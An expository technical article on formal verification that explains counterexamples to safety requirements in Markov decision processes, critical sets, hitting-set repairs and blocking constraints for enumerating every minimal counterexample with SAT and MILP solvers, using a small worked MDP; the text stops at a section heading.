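# Finding several different counterexamples to a safety requirement by blocking constraints

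## What is a counterexample to a safety requirement?

In formal verification, a counterexample is evidence that a model of a system violates a requirement. Most counterexamples come from model checkers, which are programs that take a finite description of how a system moves from state to state and a requirement written in a formal logic, then work out whether the description meets the requirement. If it doesn't, the program usually gives the user a counterexample. *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, an introductory survey by Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, lists several uses for counterexamples: mainly debugging, but also generating test cases for the finished system, finding attacks that show how a program leaks confidential data, and correcting a model that was too coarse.

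Tools usually return a single counterexample, although a system may fail in several unrelated ways. To find another, one can add a blocking constraint, a condition that excludes the counterexamples already found, to the solver's problem and solve it again. The constraint depends on what a counterexample consists of. For an ordinary safety requirement, a counterexample is one run of the system, but for a requirement that limits a probability, it is usually larger than a single run.

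### A bad state that must never occur

In the textbook sense, a safety requirement is that something bad never happens. *Counterexamples in Model Checking* (Debbi, 2018) gives the simple example G¬error, where G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not". For a lift, the error might be that the doors are open while the car is moving.

One trace is enough to refute such a requirement. A trace is a sequence of states that starts where the system starts, in which each state can follow the one before it, and here it must end in the bad state. An engineer can replay it step by step: the car stands at a floor, someone presses a button, the car begins to move, the doors open. Nothing about the system's other runs could rescue the requirement after that. Some model checkers search breadth-first, so that the trace they return is as short as possible. (Requirements of the opposite kind, that something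 good eventually happens, need an infinite trace as counterexample, in practice a finite run-up followed by a loop that repeats for ever.)

One way to find a trace is to hand the search to a SAT solver. A SAT solver takes a propositional formula, that is, a formula built from true/false variables with "and", "or" and "not". It returns values for the variables that make the formula true, or it reports that no such values exist. To look for a trace of n steps, one describes the state at each step i with its own copy $v_i$ of the system's variables and writes

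$$\text{init}(v_0) \wedge \text{trans}(v_0,v_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \text{trans}(v_{n-1},v_n) \wedge \text{bad}(v_n).$$

The constraints require that the run begins in the initial state, that every step is one the system can take, and that the last state is bad. If the solver finds values that satisfy them, those values describe the trace. If it finds none, the system has no such trace of n steps, though it may have one of another length.

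### Markov decision processes and policies

For many systems, requiring that a bad state is never reached is too strict. A radio link loses messages and a robot's wheels slip, so some chance of reaching a bad state remains whatever the designer does, and the sensible requirement is a limit on that chance. The model must then include probabilities, as well as choices if the system or the agent controlling it can act in more than one way.

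A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states S, an initial state s0, a finite set of actions A, labels that mark some states as unsafe, and a function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) adds a reward function because its MDPs summarise the experience of a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Rewards do not affect whether a safety requirement holds.

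An action taken in a particular state is a state-action pair. The following small MDP has six of them, each with its own letter.

| Pair | Taken in | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| a | s0 | the unsafe state with probability 0.4, otherwise a safe end |
| b | s0 | s1 |
| c | s0 | a safe end |
| d | s1 | the unsafe state with probability 0.5, otherwise a safe end |
| e | s1 | s2 with probability 0.8, otherwise a safe end |
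| f | s2 | the unsafe state with probability 0.5, otherwise a safe end |

A policy, also called a scheduler in verification papers, is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Fixing a policy removes all choice from the model and leaves a Markov chain, in which only chance determines the next state. Every event then has a definite probability, including ever reaching an unsafe state.

Ji and Filieri write the safety requirement as $P_{\le\lambda}[F\ \text{unsafe}]$, where F means "eventually" and λ is the threshold. It holds if the maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state, over all policies, is at most λ. "All policies" could in principle include rules that remember the whole past or toss coins, and there are infinitely many of those. For this kind of requirement they make no difference to the maximum, as Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2013), in *High-level Counterexamples for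 Probabilistic Automata*, recall from the standard theory: some policy that looks only at the current state, and always does the same thing there, attains it. The maximum probability p(s) from each state s solves a system of equations. It is 1 if s is unsafe, 0 if no policy can get from s to an unsafe state, and otherwise

$$p(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, p(s').$$

The small MDP has three choices in s0, two in s1 and one in s2, so it has six policies. The requirement must hold for all of them, with λ = 0.3. A policy that picks a reaches the unsafe state with probability 0.4, which exceeds λ, so the MDP violates the requirement even though a policy that picks c is perfectly safe.

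This verdict means only that the model allows behaviour that is too dangerous, not that the actual controller would ever choose *a*.

### Why one path seldom suffices

In the small MDP, the single step from s0 to the unsafe state under action a has probability 0.4, so this path alone exceeds the limit. One path is rarely enough in larger models, because a path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps and shrinks as the path gets longer. A system may instead exceed its limit through the combined probability of many improbable paths.

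Han, Katoen and Damman, in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, therefore take a set of paths as the counterexample. They call a finite path that ends in the bad state without having reached it earlier an "evidence", and a set of evidences refutes the requirement when their probabilities add up to more than the bound. In one of their examples, the bound is 0.5 and the Markov chain's evidences include five with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09. The two most probable paths add up to only 0.4, so a counterexample needs at least three paths, and the top three are enough because they add up to 0.55.

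Collecting paths in descending order of probability until their total probability exceeds the bound gives a counterexample with the fewest paths. Han and colleagues turn this into a shortest-path problem by using the negative logarithm of each transition probability as a distance. Multiplying probabilities then corresponds to adding distances, so the most probable path is the shortest one. Known algorithms for the k shortest paths can find the next most probable paths in order, without fixing k beforehand. For an MDP, one first picks a policy that violates the requirement and then collects paths in the Markov chain that the policy induces.

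Such a counterexample can need a very large number of paths. Han and colleagues show a chain with a loop where, for a bound just under 1, the smallest set has 689 paths, which differ only in how many times they go round the loop. Their larger example is a protocol in which N processes in a ring each draw a number from 1 to K, and elect a leader if at least one process's number is unique. If W of the $K^N$ possible draws contain no unique number, then $W^{R-1}(K^N - W)$ paths elect a leader in round R. With four processes and two numbers, W is 8 out of 16, which gives 8 paths in the first round, 64 in the second and 512 in the third. In their experiments with four processes, the count ran into the millions. A counterexample that large is too long for a person to read and may not fit in memory.

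When a requirement of the form "at most λ" is violated, a finite set of paths that serves as a counterexample always exists, but for "less than λ" it may not. Ábrahám and colleagues give the example of a state that returns to itself with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to the target. The chain reaches the target with probability 1, which violates "less than 1", but the probabilities of any finite set of paths to the target add up to less than 1.

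A counterexample for a Markov decision process (MDP) cannot always be arranged as a tree, a common shape for counterexamples to richer requirements without probabilities. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives an MDP and a violated requirement for which no tree-like counterexample exists.

### Critical sets

Instead of listing paths one can point to the part of the model in which they run. Ábrahám and colleagues work through a Markov chain with nine states and a threshold of 0.3. Four of the states are enough: s0 leads to s1 with probability ½, s1 leads to the target with probability ½ and to s2 with probability ½, and s2 leads back to s1 with probability ½. Everything else is deleted, in the sense that a run which would leave these four states simply counts as not reaching the target. The probability of reaching it is then

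$$\tfrac12 \cdot \frac{1}{1-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12} \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac13,$$

where the middle factor adds up all possible numbers of turns round the loop between s1 and s2. One third is more than 0.3, so four states do the work of a list of paths, and they cover infinitely many paths at once.

Wimmer and colleagues generalize this idea. The elements can be states, transitions, or the commands of the program text from which a tool generated the model. Given a set C of elements, we delete from the model whatever depends on an element outside C. The set is critical if some policy still reaches an unsafe state with probability above λ in the remaining model. In the small MDP, the elements are the six state-action pairs. If a state keeps none of its pairs, a run that arrives there stops without reaching the unsafe state.

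A critical set stays critical when pairs are added, because a policy need not use the added pairs. The set of all six pairs is therefore critical, but this isn't useful to know. The set {a, c} is also critical, although c contributes nothing to it. The goal is a critical set with no unnecessary pairs, and there are two standards for that.

A critical set is a *minimal* counterexample if removing any element ends the violation. It is a *smallest* counterexample if no other critical set has fewer elements or, where the elements carry weights, a lower total weight. With positive weights, every smallest counterexample is minimal, but a minimal one need not be smallest. The five paths from Han and colleagues give an example, with paths as the elements. The paths with probabilities 0.2, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09 add up to 0.56, above the bound of 0.5. Removing even the least probable leaves 0.47, so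 this set is minimal. It isn't smallest, because the three paths with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.15 add up to 0.55.

The literature uses "minimal" and "smallest" inconsistently. Han and colleagues, and the survey by Ábrahám and colleagues, use "minimal" for counterexamples with the fewest elements and "smallest" for the most probable of those. Wimmer and colleagues use "smallest" for counterexamples with the least total weight.

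A smallest critical set is also harder to find than a minimal one. To check that a critical set is minimal, it is enough to remove each element in turn and run the model checker on what is left, because if no single removal leaves a critical set, no larger removal can. A smallest set must be no larger than any other critical set, including those that share no elements with it. Wimmer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a critical set of at most a given weight exists is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

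### Selectors and the MILP solver

Finding a smallest critical set is therefore a job for an optimiser, and the optimiser needs the choice of elements in numerical form. A selector is a variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 and records whether an element belongs to the counterexample. The small MDP gets six of them, $x_a$ to $x_f$. The set {a, c} corresponds to $x_a = x_c = 1$ with the rest at 0, and the number of pairs in a set is the sum of its selectors. (Ji and Filieri give a selector to each transition from one state to another under an action, which is a slightly finer unit.)

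A SAT solver handles 0/1 choices well, but its formulas contain no real numbers, and the condition "probability above 0.3" needs them. A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, allows both. It has the form

$$\text{minimise } c^{T}x + d^{T}y \quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax + By \le b,$$

where the variables in x may be any real numbers and those in y must be whole. A MILP solver takes in the objective and the constraints, and returns values for the variables that satisfy every constraint and make the objective as low as possible, or a report that the constraints contradict one another. In the search for a counterexample the selectors are whole-number variables, the probabilities of reaching an unsafe state are real ones, the objective is the total weight of the selected elements, and the constraints tie the three together.

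Solvers such as SCIP and Gurobi first drop the requirement that variables be whole numbers, because the relaxed problem is easy to solve. If a selector comes out at 0.6, the solver splits the problem in two, with the selector fixed at 0 in one half and 1 in the other, and continues in each. It abandons a half as soon as the relaxed optimum there is no better than a whole-number solution it has already found. It also adds inequalities, known as cutting planes, to exclude fractional solutions. Completing this search proves that no better solution exists, whereas a plain SAT solver stops at the first solution it finds.

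The solver has to choose the policy and the critical set together. Ábrahám and colleagues point out that computing the most dangerous policy first, then looking for a small critical set inside it, can miss the smallest one. This happens in the small MDP, where the highest probability any policy attains is 0.5, by a route that begins with b and uses more than one pair.

Six pairs give only 64 possible sets, so we can find the smallest counterexample without a solver. The empty set isn't critical, because a run that can't take any action in s0 never reaches the unsafe state. Keeping b alone leads to s1, where no action is left, and keeping c alone ends safely. The pairs d, e and f belong to states that no run can enter without b, so none of them is critical alone. Keeping a alone reaches the unsafe state with probability 0.4 > 0.3, so {a} is the smallest counterexample and the only one with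 a single pair.

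## Why is one counterexample not enough?

The smallest counterexample in the small MDP is {a}. If an engineer responds by disabling a, the maximum probability of reaching the unsafe state stays at 0.5, because the most dangerous policy goes through b and d and never takes a.

The model is small enough that the other counterexamples can be found by hand. An unsafe run that doesn't take a must leave s0 by b, since c ends safely. In s1 it can take d, or e and then f. With λ = 0.3, this gives exactly three minimal counterexamples.

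| Minimal counterexample | Route to the unsafe state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | straight from s0 | 0.4 |
| {b, d} | through s1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| {b, e, f} | through s1 and s2 | 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |

The smallest counterexample is therefore not the most probable one. Each of the three counterexamples also belongs to a different policy, which is Ji and Filieri's stated reason for wanting more than one.

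### Repairs as hitting sets

Suppose the engineer can repair the model only by disabling state-action pairs, and call a set of pairs a repair if the requirement holds once they are gone. A repair that leaves both b and d in place can't work, because the policy that uses them is still available. The same goes for the other two counterexamples, so every repair must contain at least one pair from each of them. That is also sufficient. Every critical set contains a minimal one, so if no minimal counterexample survives intact, what remains of the model isn't critical. In symbols, for a set of pairs R,

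$$R \text{ is a repair} \iff R \cap C \neq \emptyset \text{ for every minimal counterexample } C.$$

A hitting set of a collection shares at least one element with every set in the collection. In the small MDP, a hitting set must contain a, the only pair in the counterexample {a}. Adding b is enough to hit both other counterexamples. Without b, the set must also contain d and either e or f. The minimal repairs are therefore {a, b}, {a, d, e} and {a, d, f}.

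Some of this is visible only with the full list. The pair a is in every repair, while c is in no minimal counterexample and can stay. No pair occurs in all three counterexamples, so changing one pair is not enough. Ghassabani, Whalen and Gacek, in *Efficient Generation of All Minimal Inductive Validity Cores*, draw similar conclusions for requirements that hold. Their sets consist of model elements that together suffice for a proof. An element is a "must" if it occurs in every minimal set and a "may" if it occurs in only some. If there are no "must" elements, the design meets the requirement in more than one way, as expected of a fault-tolerant system.

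The hitting-set relation comes from the diagnosis of faulty devices. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) starts from a description of how a device should behave and an observation that contradicts it. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the observation. Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflict sets.

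His example is a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three bits. It receives 1, 0 and 1 and gets both output bits wrong. The minimal conflict sets are {X1, X2} and {X1, A2, O1}, where X1 and X2 are exclusive-or gates, A2 is an and-gate and O1 is an or-gate. The diagnoses are {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}. The conflict sets and diagnoses match those of the small MDP without a, with b corresponding to X1, d to X2, e to A2 and f to O1.

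A complete list of minimal repairs also determines the minimal counterexamples. The minimal hitting sets of the repairs {a, b}, {a, d, e} and {a, d, f} are the counterexamples {a}, {b, d} and {b, e, f}. Marques-Silva and Mencía, in *Reasoning About Inconsistent Formulas*, describe the same duality for contradictory sets of logical statements, between the minimal sets that cause a contradiction and the minimal sets whose removal resolves it. Reliability engineers know it from fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine into a system failure. An example in *BFL* (2022) has two minimal sets of events that bring the system down, {IW, H3} and {IT, H2}, and four minimal sets of events whose absence keeps it up. Each of the four contains one event from each pair. With n such disjoint pairs there would be $2^n$ of these sets, so a short list of counterexamples can have a very long list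 of repairs.

The argument depends on repairs only removing behaviour. If the engineer redirects a to s1, the counterexample {a} disappears, but {a, d} and {a, e, f} become new ones, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. Removing behaviour can also be unsafe. The repair {a, d, e} leaves no action in s1, and the model treats a run that gets there as stopping harmlessly, which is reasonable for a robot in a corridor but not for an aircraft in flight. Of the three repairs, only {a, b} leaves an action in every state that a run can still enter, but it also makes s1 unreachable, which is a poor choice if the system has work to do there.

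### How the objective selects the failure

A solver returns {a} because it minimises the number of pairs. If it maximised the probability of the violation instead, it would return {b, d} first. It can also return {b, e, f} if it minimises the total weight of the pairs. For example, if b, e and f each have a weight of 0.1 and every other pair has a weight of 1, the total is 0.3 for {b, e, f}, 1 for {a} and 1.1 for {b, d}.

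The same trick works for any minimal counterexample C in any model. Suppose the elements of C have small weights that add up to less than 1, and every other element has a weight of 1. No proper subset of C is critical, so every other critical set contains an element from outside C and weighs at least 1. Any minimal counterexample can therefore be optimal, and which one the engineer sees first depends on the choice of what to minimise.

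Ji and Filieri deliberately use an objective that favours actions with a high Q-value, the learning agent's current estimate of the total reward it will collect after taking that action in that state. The agent tends to choose such actions, so the counterexample shows a failure that the agent is likely to run into soon. However, a violation through actions the agent currently rates low may go undetected until its estimates change. Model checkers that search breadth-first have a different bias, towards failures that need only a few steps.

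### What the number of counterexamples means

The probabilities in the table add up to 1.3, which can't be a probability. Each belongs to a different policy, and the requirement concerns only the policy with the highest probability. The number of counterexamples doesn't indicate how high that probability is either. A model with a hundred minimal counterexamples may have a maximum probability of 0.31, while a model with only one may have a maximum of 0.9.

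The number of counterexamples also doesn't measure how many things are wrong. Of the 64 sets of pairs in the small MDP, 42 are critical, but 39 of those just add pairs to one of the three minimal counterexamples. Even the number of minimal counterexamples depends on how the modeller wrote the model. If s0 had a second action with exactly the same effect as a, there would be a fourth minimal counterexample but no new danger. Separate counterexamples can also have a common fix, since disabling b eliminates both {b, d} and {b, e, f}.

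The gap between the number of counterexamples and the number of kinds is much wider for traces, because a run that repeats a harmless loop once more is formally a new counterexample. In *Counterexample Classification*, Vick, Kang and Tripakis (2021) sorted hundreds of thousands of counterexamples to a security protocol into a handful of classes. An engineer would learn little more about the system from another hundred traces of a known kind.

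### Repairing and re-checking

One could object that the engineer doesn't need a list of counterexamples. The engineer can repair the one the tool returns, run the tool again, and repeat until it finds no more. The last check covers every policy, so the repaired model meets the requirement just as surely as one repaired from a complete list.

Existing repair tools work from one counterexample for each failed requirement. *PAT-Agent* (2025) presents a system that generates a formal model, checks it with the model checker PAT and uses a minimal trace for each failed requirement to guide the repair. The system prioritizes the actions nearest the violation and stops after five rounds because further rounds brought diminishing returns in the paper's experiments.

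In the small MDP, the loop must end because each round disables another pair and there are only six. If the engineer disables the action nearest the violation each time, the first check returns {a}, and the engineer disables a. The second returns {b, d}, and the engineer disables d. The third returns {b, e, f}, and the engineer disables f. The fourth finds no counterexample. The result {a, d, f} is a valid repair, but it disables three pairs when disabling just a and b would have been enough.

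If the engineer responds to the third check by disabling b, the result is {a, b, d}, which is worse because disabling d was unnecessary. Without b, no run reaches s1. The final check shows only that the requirement holds, so to find out that d can be re-enabled, the engineer has to re-enable the pairs one at a time and check again after each. This produces a minimal repair, but not necessarily the best one.

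Fixing one counterexample at a time can lead to unnecessary changes when minimal counterexamples share elements. If they share none, every repair must change one element from each, so a loop that fixes one per round makes as few changes as possible, whatever order they arrive in. The loop is therefore a good choice when failures are unrelated and checks are quick, but a worse one when each round involves a redesign, a safety review or a new training run. The engineer may then go through three rounds of changes when they could have found a single sufficient change by looking at the whole list first.

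A single failure can also be a very poor guide to the repair. Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2017), in *Model Based Diagnosis of Multiple Observations with Implicit Hitting Sets*, construct a faulty system with a series of failing tests. Each test except the last, analysed alone, has

$$4^k + 4^{\lfloor k/2 \rfloor} + 4^{\lceil k/2 \rceil} + 1$$

possible diagnoses, where k sets the size of the system. For k = 10 that is 1,050,625. Only one of them, which blames two clauses of the formula, is right for all the tests.

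*Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2025) gives a more everyday case, a 16-line program that should print the largest of three numbers but has wrong conditions in lines 5, 8 and 11. The existing tool BugAssist diagnoses three failing tests separately and selects the most frequent diagnosis, which is lines 4 and 13, where the program reads the input and prints a result. SNIPER, another existing tool, combines the diagnoses from the separate tests. It finds the three faulty lines but also returns 1,296 redundant alternatives. Putting all the tests into one optimisation problem yields only minimal diagnoses. Both examples were constructed to make the point, so they don't show how often separate analysis gives results this poor.

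If the system is a neural network, the loop of finding a counterexample and repairing the network may never end. Each repair changes the network's parameters, which can bring back an old failure while removing a new one. Repair algorithms therefore keep every earlier counterexample as a constraint. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) notes that if the loop uses a verifier and terminates, the resulting policy is safe, but that it may not terminate. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, prove that the loop terminates for simple models such as linear classifiers, and that it can fail to terminate for networks whose requirement covers an unbounded set of inputs. It is not known whether the loop always terminates in the usual case, where the inputs are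 bounded.

Boetius and colleagues repaired aircraft collision-avoidance networks and a network that recognises handwritten digits. Repair was consistently faster when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample than when it searched for the worst one. Searching for the worst often took fewer rounds, but each round took longer. Both methods used one counterexample per round, so the experiments don't show whether using several would be better still.

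The engineer can keep the loop and avoid most of its waste by recording every counterexample and, after each one, working out a new repair from all of them instead of adding to the old repair. In the small MDP, the first two checks return {a} and, say, {b, d}, so the smallest hitting sets are {a, b} and {a, d}. If the engineer tries {a, b}, the third check passes, and the loop never has to find the counterexample {b, e, f}. If the engineer tries {a, d}, the third check returns {b, e, f}, which leaves {a, b} as the only hitting set with two pairs, and the fourth check passes. No smaller repair can exist, because any repair must hit the counterexamples already found.

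Reiter's algorithm already works this way, calling a theorem prover for a new conflict set only when the ones found so far are not enough. (The published version can miss diagnoses, and Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson corrected it.) *Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) applies the loop to security protocols. Its counterexamples are attacks, and its repairs are sets of assumptions (such as a key staying secret) that rule out the attacks. If every attack the verifier reports is minimal, the loop finds all minimal repairs in at most as many checks as there are minimal attacks and minimal repairs combined. For the small MDP, that would be at most 3 + 3 = 6 checks, compared with 64 for trying every set.

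Mittal and Thakkar also show why one might want all the repairs. In 2005, researchers found an attack on PKINIT, an extension of the Kerberos login protocol, and two repairs were considered. A verifier confirms within seconds that both stop the attack. The dispute was over what each repair relied on, such as which keys had to stay secret, and re-checking the repairs couldn't settle it. A common shortcut starts with every assumption and drops them one by one as long as the protocol stays secure. It finds only one set of assumptions and can't detect others.

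An engineer who will accept any repair can skip the counterexamples. *Model and Program Repair via SAT Solving* (2007) encodes the repair problem as a propositional formula, so one run of a SAT solver handles all counterexamples implicitly and finds a repair if one exists. The repair problem is NP-complete, and deciding whether at most k assumptions suffice is also NP-hard in Mittal and Thakkar's setting. Either way, the engineer learns how to make the model safe, but not necessarily all the ways it was unsafe.

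## How does a blocking constraint force a solver to find something new?

To list the ways in which a model is unsafe, the engineer can go on using the solver that found the first counterexample. A solver returns some solution of the constraints it has. Once a new constraint rules out the first counterexample, the solver must either return a different one or report that there isn't any. The whole method is a loop:

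1. Run the solver.
2. If it reports that no solution exists, stop. Otherwise record the set C of elements whose selectors are 1.
3. Add a constraint that C violates.
4. Go back to step 1, keeping every constraint added so far.

Step 4 keeps the old constraints because a solver with only the latest one could alternate between two counterexamples forever.

The same loop can be used for AllSAT, or all-solutions satisfiability, which means listing every assignment that makes a propositional formula true. The obvious method is to call a SAT solver, exclude the assignment it returns, and call it again. A formula with m solutions takes m + 1 calls, because the list is known to be complete only when a call finds nothing. *A Comparative Analysis of Backbone Algorithms for Configurable Software Systems* (2026) describes this procedure for models in which a solution is a permitted combination of software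 features, and concludes that it works only for the tiniest models. The number of solutions grows exponentially with the number of variables, and each constraint in this procedure excludes only one solution, although a constraint can exclude far more.

### The exact form and the superset form

The most cautious constraint excludes C and nothing else:

$$\sum_{i \in C} (1 - x_i) + \sum_{i \notin C} x_i \ge 1.$$

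A term in the first sum is 1 if the new set leaves out an element of C. A term in the second is 1 if the new set includes an element that C lacks. The left-hand side therefore counts the differences between the two sets, and only C itself has none. (With a larger number on the right, the next set would have to differ in more places, which is one way to enforce diversity.) A SAT solver takes the same condition as a clause, meaning a list of variables and negated variables joined by "or":

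$$\bigvee_{i \in C} \neg x_i \;\vee\; \bigvee_{i \notin C} x_i.$$

For the counterexample {a} in the small MDP, the clause is $\neg x_a \vee x_b \vee x_c \vee x_d \vee x_e \vee x_f$. It allows {a, c}, a different set that represents the same failure.

The stronger form excludes C together with all its supersets. As a linear constraint and as a clause, it reads

$$\sum_{i \in C} x_i \le |C| - 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bigvee_{i \in C} \neg x_i.$$

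Both versions of the superset form require at least one element of C to be missing from the next set. For {a} the constraint is $x_a \le 0$, so a can't occur again. For {b, d} it is $x_b + x_d \le 1$, which still allows b without d or d without b. The superset clause is the first half of the exact clause, so there are fewer ways to satisfy it and it excludes more sets. In a model with n elements, the exact form removes one of the $2^n$ selector sets, while the superset form removes $2^{n-|C|}$ of them, so smaller counterexamples give stronger constraints.

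### Forty-two results or three

The small MDP has 64 selector sets, of which 42 are critical. Suppose the solver minimises the number of pairs and may set a selector to 1 even if the violating policy never uses that pair. With superset blocking the loop runs like this:

| Run | Solver returns | New constraint | Critical sets it removes | Critical sets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a} | $x_a \le 0$ | 32 | 10 |
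| 2 | {b, d} | $x_b + x_d \le 1$ | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | {b, e, f} | $x_b + x_e + x_f \le 2$ | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | no solution | | | |

Four runs give the three minimal counterexamples and the proof that there are no others.

With exact blocking, each run removes one critical set, so the loop takes 43 runs and lists all 42. It can also take many runs to reach the useful ones. One critical set has a single pair, six have two pairs, fourteen have three, fourteen have four, six have five, and one has all six. After {a}, the solver can return any of the six sets with two pairs: {b, d} and the five padded copies {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {a, e} and {a, f}. The objective ranks these six equally, so {b, d} may come anywhere from second to seventh. The counterexample {b, e, f} has three pairs, so it may come anywhere from the eighth run to the twenty-first.

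Padding becomes a bigger problem as models grow. With 100 state-action pairs, a counterexample of one pair has 99 padded copies of size two, so an engineer who asks for ten results may well get ten versions of the same failure.

The number 42 depends on the encoding. If further constraints limited the selection to pairs that the policy uses on some run, only {a}, {b, d} and {b, e, f} would remain as solutions, and exact blocking would also list three. In other models these constraints wouldn't be enough, because a violating policy can use pairs on harmless branches that the violation doesn't need.

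### Why the loop misses no minimal counterexample

Superset blocking discards 39 critical sets in the small MDP without examining them. This is safe if adding elements to a critical set never ends the violation, every element has a positive weight (1 if the objective is size), and every run is optimal. A run is optimal if the solver returns a lightest critical set among those the constraints still allow, and reports that there is no solution only when none exists. Under these assumptions, the loop returns every minimal counterexample exactly once and nothing else.

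*Every returned set is minimal.* Suppose the solver returns C although some proper subset D of C is critical. D is lighter than C because weights are positive. D also satisfies all the blocking constraints. Each one excludes only the sets that contain some earlier counterexample B, and if D contained B, C would contain it too and the solver couldn't have returned C. So the solver could have returned the lighter set D, which contradicts the optimality of C.

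*No set comes back.* Every set contains itself, so the constraint for C excludes C.

*When the loop stops, the solver has returned every minimal counterexample.* Let M be a minimal counterexample. M is critical, so only a blocking constraint can have excluded it, which means that M contains some returned set B. B is also critical, and M has no critical proper subset, so B = M and the solver has returned M.

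*The loop stops.* Each round excludes at least one more selector set, and there are finitely many.

In the proof, "minimal" means that no proper subset is critical. Under the first assumption, this is equivalent to the definition, which is that no single element can be removed.

That assumption holds for an MDP because a policy need not use an added pair. It would fail for a controller that picks at random among the available actions. With only a available in s0, such a controller reaches the unsafe state with probability 0.4, but with both a and c available, the probability drops to 0.2, below the threshold of 0.3. A set that contains a known counterexample may therefore be safe, and a larger set may be unsafe for a different reason, which the constraint would keep the solver from finding.

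If some weights are zero, the solver can again return sets with unnecessary elements. For example, if c has zero weight, {a} and {a, c} tie, and the solver may return {a, c}. The constraint $x_a + x_c \le 1$ still allows {a}, so the solver can then return the same failure again. An objective that maximises the probability of the violation always has this defect. The set of all six pairs and {b, d} both reach the maximum of 0.5, and if the solver returns all six pairs, the superset constraint excludes only that set.

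The argument that no minimal critical set is missing doesn't depend on the weights or on the solver returning optimal sets. A solver that returns arbitrary critical sets will still find every minimal one, as long as it is correct when it finally reports that no solution remains. But the list can be longer. In the worst case, a solver that returned the critical sets of the small MDP from largest to smallest would list all 42, even with superset blocking. If a run ends because it runs out of time, the solver hasn't shown that no solution remains, so the list may be incomplete.

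If every run returns an optimal solution, the solutions also come out in order of weight, lightest first, because each new constraint only removes solutions and so the best remaining weight never falls. Morgado, Liffiton and Marques-Silva, in *MaxSAT-Based MCS Enumeration*, use this ordering to collect only the smallest minimal correction sets, the equivalent of minimal repairs for a contradictory system of constraints. Their loop can stop as soon as a result is larger than the one before. They also point out that weights do not affect which sets are minimal. One can therefore enumerate by size alone, which is usually easier for the solver, and sort the finished list by weight. This only helps if the loop runs to the end, so an engineer who wants just the ten lightest counterexamples out of thousands needs the weights in the objective from the start.

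### Shrinking a solution before blocking it

Optimal runs take a lot of computation because finding a smallest critical set is NP-hard. The alternative is to accept any critical set and cut it down before blocking it.

AllSAT solvers have long used a similar method to block many assignments with one clause. A partial assignment gives values to only some of the variables. If it already makes the formula true and leaves $k$ variables open, it stands for $2^k$ complete assignments, and one clause can block them all. *Exploiting Partial-Assignment Enumeration in Optimization Modulo Theories* (2025) describes the basic procedure, which starts with a complete assignment and drops one value at a time, keeping each change if the formula is still satisfied. The result is minimal, but dropping the values in a different order can give a different minimal result.

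In the small MDP, a selector set is critical if it satisfies

$$x_a \vee \big(x_b \wedge (x_d \vee (x_e \wedge x_f))\big).$$

The complete assignment for {a} sets $x_a = 1$ and the other five selectors to 0. The formula is true whatever values those five take, so the zeros can be dropped. This leaves $x_a = 1$, which is blocked by the clause $\neg x_a$, the superset form. Superset blocking is thus ordinary AllSAT blocking with the zeros dropped, which is allowed by the assumption that adding elements keeps the formula true. If the solver returns {a, b, d} instead, some of the ones can be dropped as well. Dropping a first leads to {b, d}, while dropping b or d first leads to {a}.

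In the formula for a trace, 0 and 1 have no such asymmetry, since a variable may record whether a door is open. The superset form makes no sense there, but shrinking still works. If ten input bits don't affect the rest of a run, exact blocking lists the run 1,024 times, while blocking after shrinking lists it once.

*Enumerating Infeasibility* (Liffiton and Malik, 2013) presents MARCO, a complete enumeration method built around shrinking. MARCO was designed for contradictory systems of constraints, but it needs only a test for whether a given set is critical, which a probabilistic model checker could provide. It keeps a formula over the selectors, called the map, whose solutions are the sets it hasn't classified yet. At first, every set is a solution. In each round, a SAT solver picks one, and the next step depends on whether that set is critical.

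- If the set is critical, MARCO removes elements until it is minimal, reports it, and blocks it with all its supersets.
- If the set is not critical, MARCO adds elements until any further one would make it critical. It then blocks the enlarged set Z with all its subsets, using the clause $\bigvee_{i \notin Z} x_i$.

In the small MDP, one of these enlarged sets is {c, d, e, f}. Its clause is $x_a \vee x_b$, so a violation needs a or b. The pairs in that clause form the repair {a, b}, and the enlarged sets {b, c, f} and {b, c, e} give the other two repairs in the same way. Six rounds therefore yield the three minimal counterexamples and the three minimal repairs, in some order, and in the seventh round the map has no solution. Liffiton, Previti and colleagues (2015) prove in *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* that the map runs out of solutions exactly when the method has found all the minimal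 sets on one side and all the maximal sets on the other.

Using MARCO on an MDP would replace a few hard optimisation problems with many runs of a model checker, up to one for each element that MARCO tries to remove or add. Liffiton, Previti and colleagues aimed to produce results steadily when a full list is out of reach, ideally with each result taking no more computation than finding a single minimal set from scratch. The drawback is that one may not know which counterexample is smallest until MARCO's loop has ended, whereas a size-minimising solver returns a smallest one first.

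### Which variables the constraint should mention

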